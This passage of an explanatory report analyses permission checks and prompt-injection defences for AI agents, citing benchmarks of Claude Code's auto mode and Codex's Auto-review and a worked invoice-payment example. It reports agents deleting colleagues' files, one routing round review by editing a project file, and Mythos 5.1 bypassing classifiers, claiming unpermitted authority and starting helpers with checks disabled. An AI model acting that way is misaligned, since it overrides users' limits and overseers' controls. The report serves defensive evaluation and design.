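Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval as containing severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

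Users do object when the question is worth their time. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some of those rejections are probably about quality rather than permission, but a plan at least lets a person correct the task's scope once, before the agent acts.

### Why an independent test found 81% missed

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests that left the scope of a task unclear. The agent had to delete branches or stored files, cancel jobs, or restart services where there were similar items belonging to other people. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 unauthorized actions, or 81%. In branch clean-up tasks, it let through 17 of 22, although Anthropic lists deleting remote branches as an example of what auto mode should block.

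Ji and colleagues warn against comparing this rate directly with Anthropic's 17%. They built their test around unclear permission, while Anthropic collected mistakes from everyday work. The classifier also never reviewed 51 of the 115 missed actions. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored file, it edited the project file that listed the stored files, and auto mode doesn't review edits inside the project. Improving the classifier wouldn't fix this failure of complete mediation. Of the 91 unauthorized actions the classifier did review, it missed 64 (70%), and it blocked 32% of the authorized actions it reviewed.

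*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 tasks from an earlier study. The agents attempted 143 unauthorized actions, and 132 of them broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the earlier tool results. For example, a user asks an agent to delete old experiment files from a range of tickets. The answer key allows it to delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't say so. The permission checker approves deleting a colleague's files, and a careful person who knew only the request might do the same.

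Ji and colleagues describe their answer key as a mechanical application of the limits stated in each request, but Yang and colleagues' finding casts doubt on that. Much of the 81% is probably due to missing information rather than poor judgment. The colleague's files were at risk either way, and a checker that lacked the rule could still have blocked the deletion and asked whether it was allowed.

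### Supplying the rule and the facts

Yang and colleagues then replayed the recorded actions without carrying them out, changing one thing at a time. Stronger models didn't help. Codex's checker missed 77 of 84 unauthorized actions with its usual model and 82 with a stronger one. With a stronger model, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the model refused to answer the second-stage questions, which Claude Code treats as a block.

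Adding a sentence about scope helped a great deal. Typically, the sentence allowed the agent to delete only files in the development area that belonged to a particular user and part of the program. The table shows the average share of unauthorized actions missed across ten model settings in a common test procedure.

| What the checker received | Original request | Request with scope stated |
|---|---|---|
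| User's request and tool calls | 58% | 9% |
| The same, plus tool results | 62% | 2% |
| The same, plus each target's current owner and status | 59% | 1% |

To recognize that a command affecting a colleague's file is unauthorized, a checker needs both the rule that colleagues' files are off limits and the name of the file's owner. Tool results made the largest difference for commands that cancel a job by number. With the scope stated, checkers missed 60% of the unauthorized cancellations without tool results and 4% with them.

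Stating the scope to the products' own checkers cut their miss rates from 67–92% to 8–26% and also reduced false blocks. When the agents received the scope and repeated the 128 tasks, none attempted an unauthorized action. However, the scope statements came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, while real users would leave things out.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode's classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The rule was already fairly clear, but the classifier lacked facts it needed to apply it. Anthropic then gave it more information, including whether a repository (a project's store of code) is public or private and whether it holds unsaved work. The same command to upload code can be routine if the destination is private and a leak if it is public. The miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell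 from 12% to 7%. On a set that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic also added rules on handling data, so the improvement can't be attributed to the new information alone.

Claude Code hides tool results from its classifier, which leaves the classifier with less information. Software can restore some of the missing information by looking up a few chosen details and giving them to the classifier, without passing on anything an attacker has written in a file.

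### Codex's reviewer at the sandbox boundary

Codex runs its agent inside a sandbox, and a second agent reviews requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280, and the reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask a person after the other three. With manual approval, people would have had to review all 720 requests.

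| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What skips review | Harmless tools, specifically allowed commands and edits in the project folder | Anything the sandbox and its rules already allow |
| What the reviewer sees | User messages and tool calls, plus selected facts | User messages, tool calls, tool results and the agent's visible messages |
| Can it look things up? | The software supplies some facts | Yes, with read-only checks, though it rarely does |
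| Overeager actions caught in the developer's own test | 83% of 52 real cases | 90.3% of synthetic cases |

The last row doesn't show which is better, because the cases differ. In Yang and colleagues' test, Codex's checker initially approved 93% of unauthorized actions and Claude Code's approved 54%, but this isn't a fair comparison either, because each checker was judging its own agent's actions.

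Codex's reviewer rates both how well the user has authorized an action and how risky it is. Even when it has the deciding fact, it sometimes approves actions that it rates as poorly authorized. In one run with the scope stated, it gave that rating to 76 of the 84 unauthorized actions. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 it considered high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 it considered medium-risk, usually because the effects seemed small or reversible.

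Both developers acknowledge limits. Trębacz and colleagues found that attackers could mislead the reviewer into approving commands. The reviewer also does not check actions that stay inside the sandbox, even harmful ones. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Designing a request for approval

A poor approval request would ask Ava to allow three payments to supplier 3317, totalling $8,600. She would probably recognize the supplier and click yes. A better request would quote her instruction, "Settle up with the cleaning company," and show which payments the agent proposes to include.

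| Item | Amount | Due | What the records show | Pay now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This month's cleaning | $4,000 | Friday | Matches the purchase order | Yes |
| Next month's cleaning | $4,000 | In five weeks | The work hasn't happened yet | Ava to choose |
| Extra window cleaning | $600 | Last week | A clerk disputes the charge | Ava to choose |

The accounting system should supply every column but the last, because an agent that has misread an invoice will describe it wrongly. The request should also show what the agent decided on its own and whether the firm could get the money back. If Ava leaves a choice blank, the payment program shouldn't send that payment.

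Ava's approval should cover only what she saw. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex lets a user override a denial for one retry of the exact action, and the reviewer still checks that retry. If the cleaning company sends a revised invoice after Ava has approved the old one, the agent must ask her again.

The agent should ask when the answer depends on something only a person knows. It doesn't need to ask Ava whether an invoice matches a purchase order, because software can check that. If it has several questions, it should ask them together at the start. Ava could also set a standing rule, such as "never pay disputed charges", which the firm could then build into the payment program.

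How often to ask depends on how carefully people read. Suppose the agent would otherwise go ahead, a share *p* of such actions is unwanted, each unwanted action costs *L*, the person catches a share *d* of them, and a prompt costs *c* in time. Asking is worthwhile if

*pdL* > *c*.

When a prompt costs $1 and the firm couldn't recover a $4,000 payment, asking a person who catches 17% of mistakes is worthwhile if more than one payment in 680 is unwanted. Unnecessary prompts tire that person, and if fatigue cuts the catch rate to 5%, the threshold rises to one in 200. Those catch rates come from testers looking at dangerous commands, so a firm should measure its own, for instance by planting a few false payments that the payment program will never send.

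Some decisions shouldn't go to a classifier. Neither a classifier nor Ava should approve a payment above Ava's limit. A classifier also shouldn't approve changes to the supplier register, spending limits or its own rules, because one wrong approval there affects every later payment. Ordinary code can reserve these decisions for someone with the authority to make them. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code applies rules that deny a tool in every mode, and it still prompts the user in auto mode when a rule requires it.

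A firm also has to check auto mode's default rules. In March, the default list of blocked actions included pushing code directly to a project's main branch. Anthropic's current configuration guide says auto mode allows pushes to any branch of the repository the agent is working in, including the main one. A team that wants a person to approve those pushes has to add the rule itself.

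## Judging whether a learned check is good enough

In Anthropic's August study, auto mode stopped 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the human testers did. Willison, who proposed the dual LLM pattern, agrees that auto mode works better than asking people to approve every step, but points out that the other 11% would still have run. Whether a firm can accept that failure rate depends on how many chances an attacker gets and how much harm each failure does.

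### Is a low failure rate security?

Bhattarai and Vu, whose theorem is that training alone cannot guarantee the separation of instructions from data, argue that "probabilistic compliance is not compliance". An attacker can keep searching for an input that works, and a 5% success rate is enough if one success exposes a password. They consider agents most dangerous when they can read untrusted text, access private data and act on the outside world, as Ava's agent can. Errors also accumulate when agents work in sequence. If each of ten agents is right 94.3% of the time, and their errors are independent, all ten are right only 56% of the time. Bhattarai and Vu want ordinary code to authorize every action, and accept that it will sometimes block legitimate work.

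Attackers do search in this way. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models and succeeded against all 13.

Defenders of learned checks compare them with what people would otherwise use. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts switched off, and 62% of users had either used that mode or told the software to stop asking about shell commands. For someone who works that way, the alternative to a classifier that misses 11% of dangerous commands is no check at all. Stricter mechanisms also block useful work, and systems such as CaMeL can cut task completion by up to 30%. Bhattarai and Vu have an unmeasured target of reducing task success by less than 10% with their own design.

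Another argument is that a model has to behave well when the layers around it fail, because its own behaviour may then be the only protection left. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 bypassed a safety classifier or a malfunctioning permission hook. In some, it claimed more permission than the user had given. Even more rarely, it started helper agents with their permission checks disabled. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored.

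Much of the disagreement arises because people compare learned checks with different alternatives. Auto mode is an improvement for a programmer who would otherwise switch off the prompts. Ava's firm has a better alternative for payments, because code can compare an account number with the supplier register. Evidence that a classifier performs better than tired people doesn't show that it performs better than this code.

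### No successes in 720 tries

The most favourable figures for auto mode come from a July 2026 test by Trajectory Labs, an outside company that Anthropic commissioned. The test used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, with planted instructions meant to cause irreversible harm, such as financial fraud or the theft of sensitive data. Trajectory Labs ran each model ten times on each scenario.

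| Model and settings | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | None in 720 tries |
| The same Claude models without the extra checks | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with full access | 19.03% |

A result of zero leaves room for a real failure rate above zero. The usual *95% upper bound* is the highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time. For *n* independent tries, it is the value of *p* that satisfies

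(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

With 720 tries, the bound is about 0.4%. But the ten tries at each scenario may be nearly repeats of each other. If a model that resists a scenario once always resists it, the test contains only 72 independent results, and the bound rises to about 4%. The right figure probably lies between the two. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also reports no successful attacks, in 129 browser scenarios. By the same arithmetic, the true rate could still be up to 2.3% per scenario. The article also notes OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

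The Trajectory Labs test is better evidence about the Claude models than about auto mode. Without auto mode, the average attack success rate of 0.09% corresponds to about two successes in 2,160 tries across the three models. If auto mode added no protection, another 2,160 independent tries would still produce no successes about one time in seven. Auto-review made a measurable difference to GPT-5.6 Sol because, without it, many more attacks succeeded against that model than against the Claude models.

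The comparison between the companies has limits. The attackers had tuned their texts against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not part of the comparison. Both products used browser tools made by Trajectory Labs, so the test did not cover the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

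### From one try to a thousand

If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 0.09% per try, an attacker has about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries. At 0.4%, the upper bound on the success rate after 720 tries with no successes, the chance is 98%. A check that blocks every attack in a test of that size could therefore still be almost certain to fail over a year of attacks.

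The formula can overstate the risk when the tries are related. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks broke an older model 4.7% of the time on one try. If tries were independent, attacks at that rate would succeed 38% of the time within ten tries and 99% within 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Repetition helped the attackers, but some combinations of task and attack kept failing.

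An attacker can also spread attempts over many targets. Anthropic points out that someone can send one hostile email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that falls for it. Ava's firm may receive only one copy, so it should count the different attacks that reach its own inbox, while a company that supplies the same agent to thousands of firms has to count the attacks that reach any of them.

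### Attackers who learn from failure

Later tests of Opus 5 gave very different results depending on the attacker and the protection.

| Test of Opus 5 | Protection | Tries that succeeded | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | Auto mode | 0% | 0 of 72 |
| Anthropic's browser tests, fixed attacks | Auto mode | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Coding tests, attacking program | Probes | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
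| Coding tests, stronger attacking program | Probes | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |

The last two rows come from Shade, the security firm Gray Swan's program that improves its attacks by learning from earlier ones. Gray Swan trained it on the same 40 scenarios it was later scored on, and it had 200 tries at each. Anthropic calls this a deliberately permissive test, because real attackers rarely know the exact set-up and repeated tries can give them away. The probes scan incoming text for planted instructions, but these coding tests left out auto mode's other layer, the classifier that judges actions. The results therefore don't contradict the zeros above them, but they support Nasr and colleagues' finding that defences which stop fixed attacks often fail against adapted ones.

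The two right-hand columns measure different things. Without probes, the weaker version of Shade succeeded in 2.68% of tries and broke 27 scenarios. Probes cut successful tries by 85%, but the program still broke 11 scenarios. A firm worried about stray hostile text can use the success rate per try, but the share of scenarios that eventually fail is more relevant if someone may attack the firm repeatedly.

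Adding layers doesn't always multiply the protection. Two checks that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but up to 10% if the same attacks fool both. One layer can even weaken another. In the stronger coding test, a classifier meant to prevent misuse for hacking diverted about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, although Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself. The requests Fable 5.1 answered may have contained attacks that were easier to resist, but a firm should still test its layers together.

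PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from a security vendor, inserts attacks based on real incidents into long office tasks. The attacks succeeded 10.0% of the time against both Opus 5 and the newer Fable 5.2, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra and 2.4% against Gemini 4 Carbon. The margins of error are 2 to 4 percentage points, so the models' ranking is less certain than the finding that attacks still work on all of them.

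Attackers can also choose a method that a benchmark doesn't include. Weeks after the Trajectory Labs results appeared, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reported a researcher's claim that a different kind of attack worked about 80% of the time. Willison agreed with the researcher that agents at risk of attack should run in a sandbox.

### Benchmarks, design checks and policy audits

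More testing can't turn a benchmark into a guarantee because, as Santos-Grueiro explained, two systems can behave identically in every test and differently afterwards. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt distinguish benchmarks from two other kinds of evidence, which bear on different questions about Ava's agent.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Attack benchmark | How often a set of planted instructions leads the agent to request a bad payment | How the agent will respond to a new attack |
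| Check of the system's design | Whether any model output could get a forbidden payment past the rules, according to a formal description of the system | Whether the running software matches the description |
| Audit of the policy | Whether the limits and permissions express what the firm wants | Whether the records of who wrote what are complete, or how the model behaves |

Each kind can also give a good result for a bad reason. An agent that attempts no payments will pass every attack benchmark, so the firm should also count the ordinary tasks it completed. A design check may pass because the description leaves no way for the violation to occur, whatever the rules are. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt look for this by weakening one rule at a time. Ava's firm could delete the comparison with the supplier register from a copy of the description and run the check again. If the check still finds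 no violation, the first pass was not evidence that the comparison works.

A policy audit has to start from what the firm wants. An auditor who only confirms that the payment program enforces Ava's $10,000 limit hasn't asked whether she should be able to make ten payments of that size in a day.

### How architectural guarantees fail

Code that always applies its rule can still fail if it receives incomplete facts. Suppose Ava copies a paragraph from a supplier's email into a note for the agent. If the software records only Ava as the author, it will treat the supplier's text as trusted. Bhattarai and Vu describe a similar gap with images, in which a filter checks typed text but not pictures, so a request hidden in a picture gets through. A firm that labels the text of its emails should also label scanned invoices.

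Actions can bypass the check, as when Mythos 5.1 started helper agents without permission checks. An outside tester also saw the model use a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside the sandbox, which Anthropic rated as low severity. A check can also cover the right tool but miss one of its inputs. If the payment program checks the amount and the account but not the currency, an agent could send 10,000 pounds under a limit of 10,000 dollars.

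Overly broad policies are harder to notice because nothing malfunctions. Many Claude Code users wrote such permission rules, though Anthropic says auto mode ignores the broadest of them while it is on. Bhattarai and Vu admit that writing good rules is difficult and that their design doesn't prevent harm from actions the rules allow.

These failures weaken the claim that an architectural check is certain to work, but it still differs from a learned one. Engineers can list the routes to the bank and close each gap for good, whatever an email contains, but they can't list all the texts that might mislead a model.

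### A decision rule for the invoice agent

A firm can compare the yearly cost of a learned check's failures with the yearly cost of an architectural check. Let *N* be the number of chances to fail each year, *p* the failure rate, *L* the loss per failure after any recovery, and *C* the cost of the architectural check, including the useful work it blocks. If the architectural check would prevent nearly all the losses, the firm should build it when

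*NpL* > *C*.

The choice of *p* depends on the adversary:

- If nobody gains from a failure, use the rate measured on the firm's ordinary work.
- If attackers send fixed texts to many firms, use the upper bound counted by scenario.
- If attackers can see the results and try again, assume they will succeed and set *p* to 1.

The one exception to comparing averages is when a single failure could cost more than the firm can bear. The firm then needs an architectural limit, no matter how low *p* is.

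Suppose 1,000 emails a year each contain instructions to pay $18,400 to a fraudster's account. If banks freeze and return 61% of stolen money, each successful fraud costs the firm $7,176. Suppose also that comparing accounts with the register costs $5,000 a year, including calls to suppliers that really have changed banks.

| Assumed failure rate | Successful frauds a year | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
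| 0.09%, the average for Claude models without the extra checks | 0.9 | About $6,500 |
| 0.4%, the upper bound if all 720 tries are independent | 4 | About $28,700 |
| 4%, the upper bound if only the 72 scenarios are | 40 | About $287,000 |

The firm should build the check at any of these rates, although it would surely step in before the fortieth fraud. A learned check alone would be cheaper only if its failure rate were below about 0.07%. To support a rate that low with a test, the firm would need about 4,300 independent tries without a success.

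The same calculation gives different results for the agent's other jobs. Nobody tries to fool the agent when it sorts 10,000 invoices into folders, and a clerk can correct a mistake for $5. Suppliers do try to fool it by writing "urgent" to be paid early, but paying a $4,000 invoice five days early costs the firm only about $3 in interest. Leaking the supplier list can't be undone and might cost $50,000, and the firm might receive 100 emails a year that try to obtain it.

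| Job | Assumed failure rate | Yearly loss with a learned check | Yearly cost of an architectural check | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort invoices into folders | 1% | $500 | $10,000, for a clerk to confirm each one | Learned |
| Decide whether to pay 1,000 "urgent" invoices early | 100% | $3,000 | $5,000, to enforce due dates and handle exceptions | Learned |
| Pay new accounts | 4% | $287,000 | $5,000, to compare accounts with the register | Architectural |
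| Answer outsiders' emails | 4% | $200,000 | $2,000, to keep the supplier list out of the agent's context | Architectural |

The firm doesn't need to measure the failure rate for the urgent invoices, because even a check that always failed would cost less than the alternative. Moderate errors in the invented figures wouldn't change the answer for the two architectural choices, because the loss is so much larger than the cost of the check.

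The firm can use learned checks behind the architectural ones. Even when the payment program limits the agent to registered accounts, a supplier can overstate an invoice or bill for goods that never arrived. A classifier may catch some of these cases, and if it misses them all, the week's token limits the loss to $30,000. If the firm can't bear that loss, it should lower the cap rather than wait for a better classifier.
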